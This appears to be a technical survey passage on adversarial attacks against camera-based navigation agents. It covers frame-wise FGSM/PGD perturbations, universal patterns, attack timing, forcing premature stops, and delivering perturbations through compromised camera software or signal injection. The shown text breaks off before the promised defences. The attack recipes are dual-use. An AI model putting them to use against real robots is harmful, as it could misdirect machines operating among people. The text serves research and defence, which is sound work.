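# Adversarial attacks on embodied navigation agents, and defences based on temporal consistency

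## How a navigation agent turns frames into movement, and what an attacker can change

An embodied navigation agent is a physical or simulated robot that moves towards a goal by choosing actions based on its sensor data. Most current agents process their camera images with neural networks, and a small, carefully chosen change to an image can completely alter a neural network's output. An adversarial attack exploits this weakness by altering the images, or the objects and lights in front of the camera, so that the robot turns the wrong way, hits something or stops in the wrong room. A temporal-consistency defence compares or combines observations from several time steps, because a real corridor's appearance changes predictably as the robot moves through it, and an attacker's additions may not change that way. Whether they do depends on what the attacker alters and how the alteration behaves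 as the robot moves.

### One episode, step by step

Much of the research uses Habitat, a simulator that renders 3D scans of real buildings as a virtual robot moves through them. In its baseline experiments, *Habitat* (Savva, Kadian and colleagues, 2019) models the robot as a cylinder 0.2 m across and 1.5 m tall with a forward-facing camera. Each attempt at the task, called an episode, begins at a random position. At each time step the camera captures a frame, a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels with a 90-degree field of view. An encoder (a small convolutional network) compresses the frame into a short vector of features. That vector and the direction and distance of the goal go into a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a network layer that serves as memory by carrying an internal state from one step to the next. The policy, the function that maps observations to actions, uses this state to assign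 a probability to each of four actions: move forward 0.25 m, turn left 10 degrees, turn right 10 degrees, or stop. The simulator carries out the chosen action and renders the next frame, and the process repeats until the robot chooses to stop or has taken 500 actions.

Krantz, Wijmans and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond the Nav-Graph*, write the same loop compactly for an agent that follows written directions. With $v_t$ for the features of the colour frame, $d_t$ for those of the depth frame and $s$ for the encoded instruction,

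$$h_t = \mathrm{GRU}\big((v_t, d_t, s),\, h_{t-1}\big), \qquad a_t = \arg\max_a \,\mathrm{softmax}(W h_t + b).$$

In these equations, a corrupted frame can change the action $a_t$ immediately. It also changes the memory $h_t$, which feeds into every later decision, so the effect can outlast the corruption. A wrong action also takes the robot somewhere it would not otherwise have been, where even an untouched frame shows a different scene. An image classifier has no such feedback, because a wrong label doesn't change the next image. The feedback can also help the robot recover, because later clean frames still carry information about where it is. The reference paths of Krantz and colleagues average about 56 actions, so there are many steps at which an error can spread or be corrected.

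Newer agents keep the loop but replace its parts. Jiang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2026) ran seven of them in *NavTrust*. Uni-NaVid is a video-based vision-language-action model that needs neither a map nor a depth sensor. ETPNav builds a graph of places as it moves and plans over it. VLFM combines a geometric map with a pretrained vision-language model. The lasting effect of a false frame therefore varies considerably between agents. It is a distorted state vector in one and may be a map error in another.

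The choice of sensor matters too, and it affects how one should read an attack result. On scans from the Gibson dataset, Savva and colleagues found that an agent with a depth sensor reached its goal in 89% of episodes and an agent with a colour camera in 64%. An agent with no camera at all managed 62%, because every agent also had an idealised GPS and compass. The colour camera was adding very little. If an attack on the frames pushes such an agent far below 62%, the likely explanation is that the false frames are steering it wrongly, and that it is not merely short of information. (This is only a rough yardstick. An agent that learned with a camera and then loses it may do worse than one that never had one.)

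### Tasks and scenes

Most work on navigation agents uses one of three tasks. One is PointGoal, which *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents* (Anderson, Chang and colleagues, 2018) defines as reaching a specific location, typically given as coordinates relative to the agent's start. In the standard Habitat version, the agent has no map of the building.

ObjectNav replaces the coordinates with a category label such as "chair", and the agent can go to any chair. It needs some knowledge of what chairs look like and where people keep them. *ObjectNav Revisited* (Batra, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2020) recommends counting an episode as a success only if the agent stops by its own choice, within about 1 m of the object's surface, at a spot from which the object is visible.

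The third task is vision-and-language navigation, in which the agent follows a written route such as "go up the stairs, turn right, wait by the bed". *Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Anderson, Wu and colleagues, 2017) introduced it with Room-to-Room, a set of 21,567 instructions averaging 29 words. *Room-Across-Room* (2020) later added 126,000 instructions in English, Hindi and Telugu. In the original Room-to-Room, the agent jumps between panoramic photographs that are 2.25 m apart on average, and a whole route takes four to six jumps. Krantz and colleagues moved the same routes into Habitat, where the agent moves in steps of 0.25 m and turns of 15 degrees. This is a large difference for a defence that compares successive frames, because a 15-degree turn leaves 75 of the camera's 90 degrees in view, whereas a jump of over two metres can replace most of what the camera sees, so results from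 the two versions should not be pooled.

The scenes come from a few collections. Matterport3D contains scans of 90 buildings, including homes, offices and churches, and Gibson contains 572 scanned spaces. Researchers now use the larger Habitat-Matterport 3D set (HM3D) for object search. AI2-THOR instead has near-photorealistic rooms designed by 3D artists, with objects that software can move, and its RoboTHOR branch also includes real-world scenes. CARLA simulates outdoor driving. Recent benchmarks mix settings more freely. *Mine Odyssey* (2026), for example, uses reconstructions of real indoor and outdoor places.

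### How researchers score an episode

Success rate is the share of episodes that end within a set distance of the goal. Anderson and colleagues' working group asked for two refinements, both now common practice. The agent must signal that it has finished, so merely passing the goal does not count as success. The distance should follow the shortest walkable path, since a wall may separate a robot from a goal that is close in a straight line.

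The set distance varies widely. Habitat's PointGoal experiments allow 0.2 m, the working group suggests twice the robot's width, and Room-to-Room allows 3 m. A robot that stops 0.3 m from the goal therefore fails under Habitat's threshold but succeeds under Room-to-Room's. Navigation error, which needs no threshold, is the shortest-path distance in metres from the robot's final position to the goal.

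SPL, success weighted by path length, adds efficiency. For $N$ episodes, with $S_i$ equal to 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, $\ell_i$ the shortest path and $p_i$ the path taken,

$$\mathrm{SPL} = \frac{S_1 q_1 + \dots + S_N q_N}{N}, \qquad q_i = \min\!\left(1,\, \frac{\ell_i}{p_i}\right).$$

If the shortest path in an episode is 8 m and the robot reaches the goal after travelling 10 m, its SPL is 1 × 8/10 = 0.8. If an attack lengthened the robot's path to 16 m, the SPL would be 0.5. If the robot stopped outside the permitted distance from the goal, the SPL would be 0 whatever path it took.

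Batra and colleagues list several defects of SPL that matter more when someone is attacking the robot. Turning on the spot adds nothing to the path length, so an attack that spins the robot through five full circles (180 of its 500 actions in Habitat) does not lower the score if the robot still reaches the goal in time. A robot that stops just short of the goal scores zero, the same as one that never leaves the start. The all-or-nothing success term also makes averages noisy. With 100 episodes and a success rate around 50%, the standard error is five percentage points, so small differences between two attacks, or between a defended and an undefended agent, can easily be chance.

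An attacker who can trigger the stop action before the robot reaches its goal doesn't need to control its route. Reaching a distant goal takes dozens of correct moves, but a single premature stop ends the episode.

Attack success rate is the share of all episodes that succeed without the attack and fail with it. It is hard to interpret without the clean success rate, which is its upper limit. Krantz and colleagues' best agent completed 32% of episodes in unfamiliar buildings, so the success rate of an attack on it there could not exceed 32%.

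### The perturbation and its budget

In its simplest form an attack adds something to the frame. If $o_t$ is the true frame at step $t$, the agent receives

$$o'_t = o_t + \delta_t, \qquad \|\delta_t\|_p \le \epsilon,$$

where $\delta_t$ is the perturbation and $\epsilon$ the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. The subscript $p$ names the norm, which is to say the way of measuring size. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm the budget caps the change to any single pixel value. Under the $\ell_2$ norm it caps the square root of the summed squares, and the attacker may spread the change thinly or concentrate it in one corner. A colour frame of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 values. Changing each of them by 0.01 gives an $\ell_\infty$ size of 0.01 and an $\ell_2$ size of about 4.4, for exactly the same picture.

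A perturbation budget can't be interpreted without the pixel scale, even when the norm is given. Some software stores brightness as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and some as fractions from 0 to 1. *Consistent Attack* (Ying, Qiaoben and colleagues, 2023) adds one constant pattern to every frame and reports an $\ell_2$ budget divided by the square root of the number of values, which is the typical change per value. The paper sets this to 0.5 for colour frames and 0.03 for depth frames but does not state the scale. If colour runs from 0 to 255, then 0.5 is half of one brightness level, and no person would notice it. If colour runs from 0 to 1, then 0.5 is a change 255 times as large, half the distance from black to white, and would obscure most of the picture.

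Budgets of this kind suit digital changes. A poster or a lamp can alter the pixels it covers as much as the printer or bulb allows, and the limits that matter for these physical changes are the object's size and position.

Ordinary interference can also disrupt navigation. In tests by Jiang and colleagues, poor light combined with sensor noise cut the success rate of NaVid, another video-based agent, by about 29% on Room-to-Room, even though nobody had optimised the noise against NaVid. We can therefore judge how effective an attack is only by comparing it with random noise of the same size.

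### What the attacker knows and where the attacker stands

A white-box attacker has access to the model's internals and can use backpropagation, the procedure used to train neural networks, to compute the gradient, which shows how changing each pixel would raise or lower the probability of each action. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and watch the outputs. White-box access is less useful against a navigation agent than against a classifier, because the gradient covers only the policy. The next frame comes from the simulator or the building, so the attacker usually has to run whole episodes to learn where a wrong turn leads.

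An attacker's knowledge of the model is separate from their access to the frames. One attacker may have every weight of a published network but only be able to hang a picture in a hallway, while another may control the cable between camera and computer but know nothing about the model. Wang, Hu and Mu (2025), in *Safety of Embodied Navigation*, label the attacks in their survey as white-box or black-box and divide them further into physical attacks, such as patches and lighting, and model-based ones, such as jailbreak prompts and hidden backdoors. That division helps identify who could carry out an attack, but it is less useful for judging a defence that relies on temporal consistency, because it groups a constant pattern over the whole image with a patch on a piece of furniture.

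### Sorting attacks by how they behave over time

For temporal defences the natural question is what happens to the perturbation between one frame and the next. A frame-wise perturbation is computed afresh each time, so $\delta_t$ may be anything within the budget. A universal perturbation is fixed to the image: $\delta_t = \delta$ at every step, like a smear on the lens. A scene-fixed perturbation is a change to an object, surface or light, and the camera picks it up from wherever the robot happens to be. If $R(S, x_t)$ is the view of scene $S$ from position $x_t$, and $S'$ is the altered scene, the change in the frame is

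$$\delta_t = R(S', x_t) - R(S, x_t).$$

It grows as the robot approaches, slides sideways as the robot turns, and disappears behind a door.

When a robot with Habitat's camera turns 10 degrees, a poster at the centre of the frame moves about 23 pixels along with the wall it hangs on, while a universal pattern stays at the same place in the frame as the wall moves behind it.

A frame-wise attack also requires access to the data stream at every step and enough computing power to keep up with the frames, while a scene-fixed attack may need only one visit to the room. Ying and colleagues consider frame-wise attacks impractical against a moving robot and prefer the universal pattern, partly because a sticker on the sensor could produce it.

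The literature often blurs the first two cases by describing a perturbation as "applied to each frame". Wang and colleagues define the perturbation with a time index, which allows a fresh pattern at every step, and then describe the constant pattern of Ying and colleagues as applied "to each input frame". The phrase fits both attacks, but they behave quite differently under a temporal defence. If the robot stands still in front of a wall of brightness 100 and a defence averages four frames, a fresh pattern that adds 8, −8, 8 and −8 to some pixel averages out to zero, and the defence recovers the correct value of 100. A constant pattern that adds 8 each time gives an average of 108, so averaging does not remove it. If the robot turns and a different defence aligns successive frames by the wall before comparing them, the constant pattern shows up as a mismatch because it did not move with the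 wall. A poster on the wall would pass this check because it moves with the wall.

Real frame-wise perturbations may not cancel as neatly as in this example, because neighbouring frames look alike and the perturbations computed for them may well be similar. An attacker can also make them similar on purpose by limiting the change from one step to the next, $\|\delta_t - \delta_{t-1}\| \le \kappa$, which is called a temporally coupled perturbation. Setting $\kappa$ to zero gives the universal pattern, and removing the limit gives the frame-wise one.

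## Perturbations computed separately for each frame

A frame-wise attack repeats one short calculation at every time step. The attacker intercepts the frame before it reaches the policy, calculates which way to change each pixel to make the policy's top-ranked action less likely, changes the pixels as far as the budget allows, and passes the altered frame on. After the robot acts, the attacker does the same to the next frame, captured from wherever the robot now is. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) applied this calculation, already known from work on image classifiers, to trained agents playing Atari video games. Most later attacks also targeted games or simulated bodies.

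### From gradient to altered frame

Huang and colleagues used the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). Let $a^*$ be the action that the policy $\pi$ rates most probable on the true frame $o_t$. The attacker treats $a^*$ as the right answer and defines a loss that grows as its probability falls:

$$J(o_t) = -\log \pi(a^* \mid o_t), \qquad \delta_t = \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{o_t} J(o_t)\big).$$

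Each pixel value moves by $\epsilon$, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative. One backpropagation pass is enough, because the method treats the network as linear near the true frame. For a navigation agent with memory, $\pi$ also depends on the state $h_{t-1}$ and on the goal, so the attacker needs those too. The attacker could compute $h_{t-1}$ by running a copy of the agent on the same inputs.

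Such small changes work because a frame has so many pixels. Suppose the loss responded equally strongly to each of the 196,608 values in one of Habitat's colour frames. If the attacker moves every value in the harmful direction, the small effects add up. Random noise of the same size moves about half of the values the other way, so most of the effects cancel and the total is typically about 443 times smaller (the square root of 196,608). Real networks don't respond equally to every value, but *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* (Kos and Song, 2017) also found FGSM orders of magnitude more effective than random noise on the game Pong.

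Projected gradient descent (PGD) replaces the single jump with several smaller ones and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$o^{(k+1)} = \Pi_\epsilon\Big(o^{(k)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla J(o^{(k)})\big)\Big), \qquad o^{(0)} = o_t.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi_\epsilon$ moves any pixel more than $\epsilon$ from its true value back to that limit. With $\epsilon = 8$ brightness levels and $\alpha = 2$, a pixel at 100 can reach 108 in four steps and go no higher. If the gradient changes sign after the second step, the pixel's value starts to fall from 104, whereas FGSM would have moved it to 108 in a single step. Each step requires one gradient computation.

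Huang and colleagues found that an $\epsilon$ of 0.001, on pixel values from 0 to 1, often cut an agent's game score by half or more. A variant that concentrates the budget on a few pixels lowered scores further, and in Pong it added a false ball below the real one. The attack was weaker but still lowered most agents' scores when the attacker had no access to the victim's network and took gradients from another policy trained on the same game. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) ran ten steps of PGD with a budget of one brightness level (1/255) against a deep Q-network (DQN), an agent that estimates the reward that will follow each action. The agent's Pong score fell from 21, the best possible, to −21, the worst.

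### The state-adversarial decision process

The same paper models the attack as a state-adversarial Markov decision process. A Markov decision process is the standard way to describe an agent acting over time. In state $s$ the agent takes action $a$, moves to state $s'$ with probability $p(s' \mid s,a)$ and receives a reward $R(s,a,s')$, with later rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$ below 1. In the state-adversarial version, an adversary $\nu$ replaces the state that the agent observes with $\nu(s)$, chosen from a permitted set $B(s)$. The agent chooses its action from $\pi(a \mid \nu(s))$, but the next state still depends on the true $s$. For example, a car that plans its route from a false GPS position can hit a wall.

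For a fixed policy, the value of each state under the strongest adversary satisfies

$$\tilde V(s) = \min_{\hat s \in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat s) \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma \tilde V(s')\big].$$

The false observation $\hat s$ appears only in the choice of action, and the true state determines everything that follows. Because $\tilde V(s')$ appears on the right-hand side, the attacker must also account for all later steps. Finding the strongest attack is therefore itself a reinforcement-learning problem, in which the attacker is the learner and the robot is part of the environment.

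The model fits a navigation agent only loosely. It treats the observation as the state, but a camera frame shows only part of a building, so the state would have to include the robot's position and memory. It also assumes that the adversary chooses each perturbation based on the current state alone, using the same rule throughout the episode.

Zhang and colleagues prove that the loss of reward from the strongest attack is at most a constant times the largest shift that a permitted perturbation can cause in the action probabilities. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the constant is about 19,800 times the largest single reward, while no attack could cause a loss of more than 200 times that reward. The guarantee is therefore informative only if perturbations shift the action probabilities by less than about 1%. In practice, it served as a reason to train policies whose actions change little under small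 perturbations.

### Attacking the action and attacking the outcome

FGSM, as Huang and colleagues used it, does not estimate how an action affects later outcomes. It lowers the probability of the best current action but does not choose which action replaces it. Suppose a robot in a corridor would reach its goal with probability 0.90 after moving forward, 0.88 after turning left and 0 after stopping. Replacing "forward" with "turn left" is a complete success as measured by the loss $J$, but it lowers the robot's chance of reaching the goal by only two percentage points, whereas triggering "stop" reduces that chance to 0.

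Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, call attacks of the first kind myopic. They prove that common rules of thumb for choosing perturbations can miss the strongest attack, which may do slightly less harm at first so that it can lead the agent into a trap later.

Zhang and colleagues measured how large the difference can be. Their Walker2d agent, a simulated two-legged body that observes numerical readings of its own state instead of images, earned 4,620 points undisturbed. An attack that changed its actions as much as possible left it with 4,469, about the same as random noise (4,480). With the same budget, they then learned an estimate of each action's long-run value and perturbed the readings to lower that value, which left the agent with 914 points. The gap was much smaller on their Humanoid body, 1,140 against 1,036, so how much a myopic attack misses depends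 on the task. A navigation agent that can undo a wrong turn seems closer to the Walker2d case, though these experiments did not test one.

Learning the strongest attack directly is hard when the observations are images, because the attacker must choose a value for every pixel. Sun and colleagues split the job between a "director", trained by reinforcement learning, which decides how to shift the victim's action probabilities, and an "actor", which uses the victim's gradients to find pixels that produce the shift. For a Habitat agent, the director would choose changes to four probabilities instead of 196,608 pixel values. They report that this attack beat earlier ones across Atari games and simulated bodies. In a later comparison on Breakout, it was weaker than plain FGSM when both had white-box access, which can happen if the attack is poorly trained, even when its objective is right.

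Timing matters for the same reason. In Pong, a perturbation has no effect while the ball is far from the paddle. *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Hong and colleagues, 2017) describes an attack that perturbs a frame only when the gap between the agent's most and least preferred actions exceeds a threshold, and pushes the agent towards the least preferred one. On five Atari games, this did as much damage as attacking every frame while altering a quarter as many frames. The rule may work badly in corridors, where a robot may strongly prefer to move forward even though a 10-degree error is easy to correct. Kos and Song time their attacks using the agent's estimate of future reward, which seems a better guide to how much a wrong action would matter.

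Lin and colleagues also lured agents to states of the attacker's choosing. Their program predicted future frames, searched for a sequence of actions leading to the target state, altered the current frame to induce the first of those actions, and planned again from the resulting state. It succeeded more than 70% of the time. To do the same to a robot, an attacker would need a model that predicts views of the building accurately enough for planning.

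### An attack that uses its own history

All of these methods choose a perturbation without looking at the earlier ones. He, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this wastes information and train a generator, AAT, to use it. AAT is a transformer, a network that weighs earlier items in a sequence when producing the next. It reads the recent frames, actions and perturbations through three windows of 5, 10 and 20 steps. The short window is meant to capture what will change the agent's next decision, and the longer ones are meant to capture what keeps it on a bad course.

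A second component estimates each perturbation's advantage $A$, which is how much more harm it does than the attacker could otherwise expect in that situation. These estimates can be far too high in unfamiliar situations, so He and colleagues compress them to $A/(1+\lambda|A|)$. With $\lambda = 1$, an advantage of 1 becomes 0.5 and an advantage of 100 becomes 0.99. During the attack, a small network predicts the highest advantage available, and the transformer generates a perturbation to match it.

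The main tests used six Atari games, and further tests used simulated control and simulated football. In the Atari games, the $\ell_2$ budget was 1.5 for a stack of four 84 by 84 pixel images. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is a typical change of about 2.3 brightness levels per pixel. The scores below are from Breakout. PPO is another common training algorithm, and TSGE is an alternative attack that steers the victim with a deceptive policy.

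| Attack | DQN, white-box | PPO, white-box | DQN, black-box | PPO, black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 355.83 | 426.58 | 355.83 | 426.58 |
| FGSM | 34.30 | 40.56 | 118.32 | 130.26 |
| Sun and colleagues' attack | 46.35 | 65.73 | 98.48 | 99.87 |
| TSGE | 6.42 | 34.32 | 43.73 | 89.36 |
| AAT | 6.56 | 6.88 | 28.32 | 20.21 |

AAT ties with TSGE on the white-box DQN and is clearly ahead in the other three columns. Its black-box results are less certain for the game Qbert, where the published averages are identical to the white-box ones for every attack, which looks like a copying error. AAT also stayed effective against agents that had trained on attacked frames, while FGSM had little effect on them. One such DQN scored 17.88 in Pong undisturbed, 16.08 under FGSM and −10.21 under AAT, so testing it with FGSM alone would have missed its vulnerability.

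The perturbations that He and colleagues call time-correlated are not necessarily temporally coupled, because the training loss penalises the size of each perturbation but not the change from one to the next. AAT's perturbations may therefore flicker as much as FGSM's, and we can't tell from a low game score whether they do.

### How errors add up, and how agents recover

A frame-wise attack can cause a wrong action at any step. If each step independently has probability $p$ of a wrong action, the probability of at least one in $T$ steps is $1-(1-p)^T$. With $p = 0.02$ and $T = 50$, this is $1 - 0.98^{50}$, or about 64%.

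Errors on successive frames are probably not independent, because a perturbation that works on one frame will often work on the next. If the same 2% of wrong actions came in runs of five, a run would begin at 0.4% of steps, and about 18% of episodes would contain one. The errors would affect fewer episodes but affect each one more severely.

A wrong action counts as a failure only if it ruins the episode. If it does so with probability $f$, the chance of a ruined episode is $1-(1-pf)^T$, which is the 64% above when $f = 1$ but only 5% when $f = 0.05$. An attacker can raise $f$ by timing the attack carefully and choosing the target action, which may help more than raising $p$.

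*Trajectory-Diversity-Driven Robust Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on $f$ from navigation itself. The researchers compared two agents on Room-to-Room routes in unfamiliar buildings. ScaleVLN learned by imitating demonstrated routes. NavGRPO was the same agent after further training, in which it tried eight routes per instruction and learned from how they compared. For the first one, two or three steps, the researchers forced each agent to take the action its policy rated least probable, and then let it choose freely.

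| Forced bad steps | ScaleVLN success (%) | ScaleVLN SPL | NavGRPO success (%) | NavGRPO SPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.40 | 69.97 | 81.88 | 72.65 |
| 1 | 74.76 | 59.06 | 77.44 | 67.04 |
| 2 | 75.69 | 54.25 | 76.50 | 65.10 |
| 3 | 74.16 | 47.77 | 75.35 | 62.66 |

Three bad steps are a lot on routes that normally take four to six. They lowered SPL by 22.20 points for ScaleVLN and 9.99 for NavGRPO, but success rate fell by only 5.24 and 6.53 points, so most of the damage came from detours. ScaleVLN's average path efficiency in successful episodes, calculated as SPL divided by success rate, dropped from 88% to 64%. The second and third bad steps barely changed its success rate.

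These experiments added noise to the actions, not the images, so they probably overestimate how well an agent would withstand a real attack. After the forced steps, both agents saw true views of their surroundings. An attacker who controls the frames can keep falsifying them while the robot tries to recover, and the false frames may also corrupt its memory. The forced action can rarely have been "stop", or success would have collapsed, but an attacker could choose to force it.

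### Whether anyone could do this to a real robot

Ying and colleagues doubt that an attacker could compute and deliver a new perturbation for every frame of a moving robot. Computing time is the weaker of these two objections. On a machine with two graphics cards, He and colleagues measured 4 to 10 milliseconds per perturbation for FGSM and 1.5 to 2.6 for AAT, and a camera running at 30 frames per second leaves 33 milliseconds between frames. But they attacked small networks, and computing a gradient through a large vision-language model such as the one in Uni-NaVid would take far longer. A perturbation that arrives one frame late no longer fits the picture if the robot has turned 10 degrees and the scene has shifted by 23 pixels. A trained generator avoids the gradient but needs a lot of preparation. He and colleagues used 40,000 recorded episodes, most of them under existing attacks. They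 consider the data easy to obtain because an attacker can usually observe states, actions and rewards. That holds for a game or for a public model in a simulator, but not for the rewards of a robot in a private warehouse.

Delivering the perturbations is harder than computing them. The most direct route is compromised software. Robots commonly pass images from one program to another, and a malicious camera driver or relay program can set every pixel exactly. An intruder with that much control could often command the motors directly, without computing gradients, but some intruders will reach only the video link. After a subtle image attack, the logs will also show normal-looking frames and commands from the genuine policy. Signal injection, in which an attacker aims electromagnetic interference at the camera or its wiring, needs no access to the software, but it gives much coarser control,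 and the attacker cannot come close to choosing all 196,608 values freely.

Attacks with the smallest perturbation budgets in the literature assume the most access to the agent's software. Huang and colleagues point out that an $\epsilon$ of 0.001, about a quarter of one brightness level, disappears when the image is stored in whole levels. An attacker could use it only by altering the pixel values after the software has converted them to fractions. Their game agents also received the last four images together, and FGSM computes a new perturbation for the whole stack each time, so the same image can reach the policy in four different versions. An attacker on the camera cable can alter each image only once. The frame-wise attack is therefore a realistic threat mainly from someone who already has code running on the robot, and the published results overstate what attackers without that access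 can do.

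## One fixed perturbation added to every frame

Instead of computing a new perturbation for every frame, an attacker can prepare one pattern in advance and add it to every image from the camera. Tekgul and Marchal (2021), in *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, timed both approaches against an agent playing Pong. FGSM took about 1.3 milliseconds per decision, compared with 0.027 milliseconds for adding a stored pattern. Preparing the pattern took between half a minute and two and a half minutes. A stored pattern also avoids FGSM's difficulty with agents that receive several images together, because the attacker alters each image only once, as it arrives. The main difficulty is finding a single pattern that still works on frames the attacker has not seen.

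### The recipe from image classification

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, showed that such patterns exist for image classifiers. Given a classifier $k$ and images $x$ from some large collection, they looked for a pattern $\delta$ that satisfies

$$\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon, \qquad P_x\big(k(x+\delta) \ne k(x)\big) \ge 1-\rho,$$

where $\rho$ is the share of images that may keep their label. Their algorithm starts with a blank pattern and goes through a set of images one at a time. If the current pattern already changes an image's label, the algorithm moves on. Otherwise it finds the smallest extra change that would carry this image across the nearest boundary between labels, adds that change to the pattern, and shrinks the result back to the budget if it has grown too large. It makes several passes until the pattern changes enough labels.

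Patterns computed from 10,000 images, and limited to changing each pixel by at most 10 brightness levels, changed the labels of between 78% and 94% of new images, depending on the network. For one network, a pattern computed from only 500 images changed the labels of over 30% of new images. The patterns also worked to some extent on other networks. One computed for VGG-19 changed more than half of the labels in each of five others.

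Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues noticed that a fixed pattern tends to push most images towards a few dominant labels. A similar effect could make a fixed pattern especially harmful to a navigation agent, which has only four actions, because repeated errors in the same direction add up. Nine mistaken 10-degree turns to the left leave a robot 90 degrees off course, whereas nine that are each equally likely to go left or right typically leave it about 30 degrees off.

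Tekgul and Marchal applied the recipe to three Atari games. They recorded one episode, kept the moments when the agent's own value estimates showed that its choice of action mattered most, and built the pattern from those. One version of the attack adds the same pattern to every image. Another uses a different pattern for each of the four images that the agent receives together and repeats those four patterns in a cycle, so it is not strictly a universal perturbation. With pixel values from 0 to 1 and changes capped at 0.01, or about two and a half brightness levels, both versions ruined the play of almost every agent, while random noise of the same size did little. FGSM did more damage at smaller caps, as expected of an attack that fits its perturbation to each input. On the simulated bodies Walker2d and Humanoid, the attacks needed a cap of about 0.2 to work reliably.

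The same experiments also tested agents trained with Zhang and colleagues' robust training method. In Pong, such an agent kept its perfect score of 21 when the cap was 0.01, but at 0.02 the constant pattern reduced its score to −20.6.

A small set of stored patterns gives the attacker more control. The survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024) describes CopyCAT, a method by Hussenot and colleagues that computes one pattern per action, each chosen to make that action as probable as possible over a set of recorded observations. An attacker might be able to steer a Habitat agent by switching between four stored patterns, with no further computation. The perturbation would then stay constant between switches and jump at each one.

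### What the recipe leaves out when the agent moves

Ying and colleagues write the direct translation of this recipe to a navigation agent as

$$\min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\; \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi}}\big[\pi(a^*(s)\mid s+\delta)\big], \qquad a^*(s)=\arg\max_a \pi(a\mid s).$$

Here $d^\pi$ is the distribution of views the robot encounters when it is not under attack. The attacker records ordinary episodes and looks for the perturbation that most reduces the average probability of the agent's preferred action across their frames. This makes sense for a classifier, because the images arrive independently and every wrong label counts equally.

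The average gives every frame the same weight, however much a mistake there would affect the robot's navigation. Suppose one pattern makes the robot turn 10 degrees too far in 20 of 50 frames, and the robot corrects itself each time. Another pattern changes the action in only one frame, but changes it to "stop" while the robot is still several metres short of the goal. The first pattern scores 40% and the second 2%, although only the second makes the robot fail.

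The recorded frames used to fit the pattern also differ from what the robot sees during an attack, because the robot leaves its usual route as soon as the pattern works. A pattern fitted to views down the middle of a corridor may turn the robot towards a wall but have no effect on images of the wall, which gives the robot a chance to turn back.

### The disturbed decision process and its gradient

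Ying and colleagues therefore start from the outcome of the whole episode. Their δ-disturbed Markov decision process is like the state-adversarial process of Zhang and colleagues, except that the adversary chooses one fixed pattern $\delta$ before the episode begins and cannot choose again in each state. In state $s$ the agent therefore always draws its action from $\pi(\cdot\mid s+\delta)$. The attacker's objective is to minimise

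$$J_\delta(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\Big], \qquad a_t\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s_t+\delta).$$

A robot with policy $\pi$ and a camera that adds a fixed pattern $\delta$ to every frame behaves exactly like a robot with a clean camera and the policy $\pi_\delta(a\mid s)=\pi(a\mid s+\delta)$. An attacker can therefore train $\delta$ as if it were a network's weights. The policy gradient theorem, a standard result in reinforcement learning, is normally used to adjust weights to raise the expected reward, but the attacker can use it to adjust $\delta$ to lower the reward.

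The derivation is short. Let $Q_\delta(s,a)$ be the expected total reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$ with the pattern in place from then on, and let $V_\delta(s)$ be its average over the agent's actions:

$$V_\delta(s)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid s+\delta)\,Q_\delta(s,a), \qquad Q_\delta(s,a)=R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V_\delta(s').$$

The pattern does not move any walls, so $R$ and $P$ do not depend on $\delta$. Differentiating with the product rule gives

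$$\nabla_\delta V_\delta(s)=\sum_a Q_\delta(s,a)\,\nabla_\delta\pi(a\mid s+\delta)\;+\;\gamma\sum_a \pi(a\mid s+\delta)\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\nabla_\delta V_\delta(s').$$

The first sum is the effect of the pattern on the present action. The second contains $\nabla_\delta V_\delta$ again, one step later. Replacing it by the same expression over and over leaves a sum of present-action effects over every state that the disturbed robot passes through, with later states discounted by $\gamma^t$. If $d_\delta$ is the discounted distribution of those states, and since $\nabla\pi=\pi\,\nabla\log\pi$, the result is the disturbed policy gradient:

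$$\nabla_\delta J_\delta(\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_\delta,\;a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s+\delta)}\Big[Q_\delta(s,a)\,\nabla_\delta\log\pi(a\mid s+\delta)\Big].$$

This formula makes both corrections to the classifier's recipe. It uses states from $d_\delta$, the states the robot visits under attack, and weights each action by its consequences, using $Q_\delta$. The attacker only has to backpropagate through the policy network and can learn the rest by running episodes.

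The theorem assumes a policy that depends only on the current state, but the Habitat agents of Savva and colleagues also have a GRU memory, which the perturbation has already affected through every earlier frame. The formula still holds if $\nabla_\delta\log\pi$ includes this effect through memory, which requires backpropagating through all the earlier steps of the episode. Ying and colleagues write the gradient with respect to the current input alone. If their software also computes it that way, it misses the effect through memory, and the attack is weaker than it could be.

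### Reward UAP and Trajectory UAP

Ying and colleagues use the gradient in two attacks, Reward UAP and Trajectory UAP (UAP stands for universal adversarial perturbation). Both start with a blank pattern. The attacker runs a few episodes with the current pattern, estimates the gradient from them, adjusts the pattern, and repeats. At the end, the attacker scales the pattern to use the whole budget. The two attacks differ in how they estimate $Q_\delta$.

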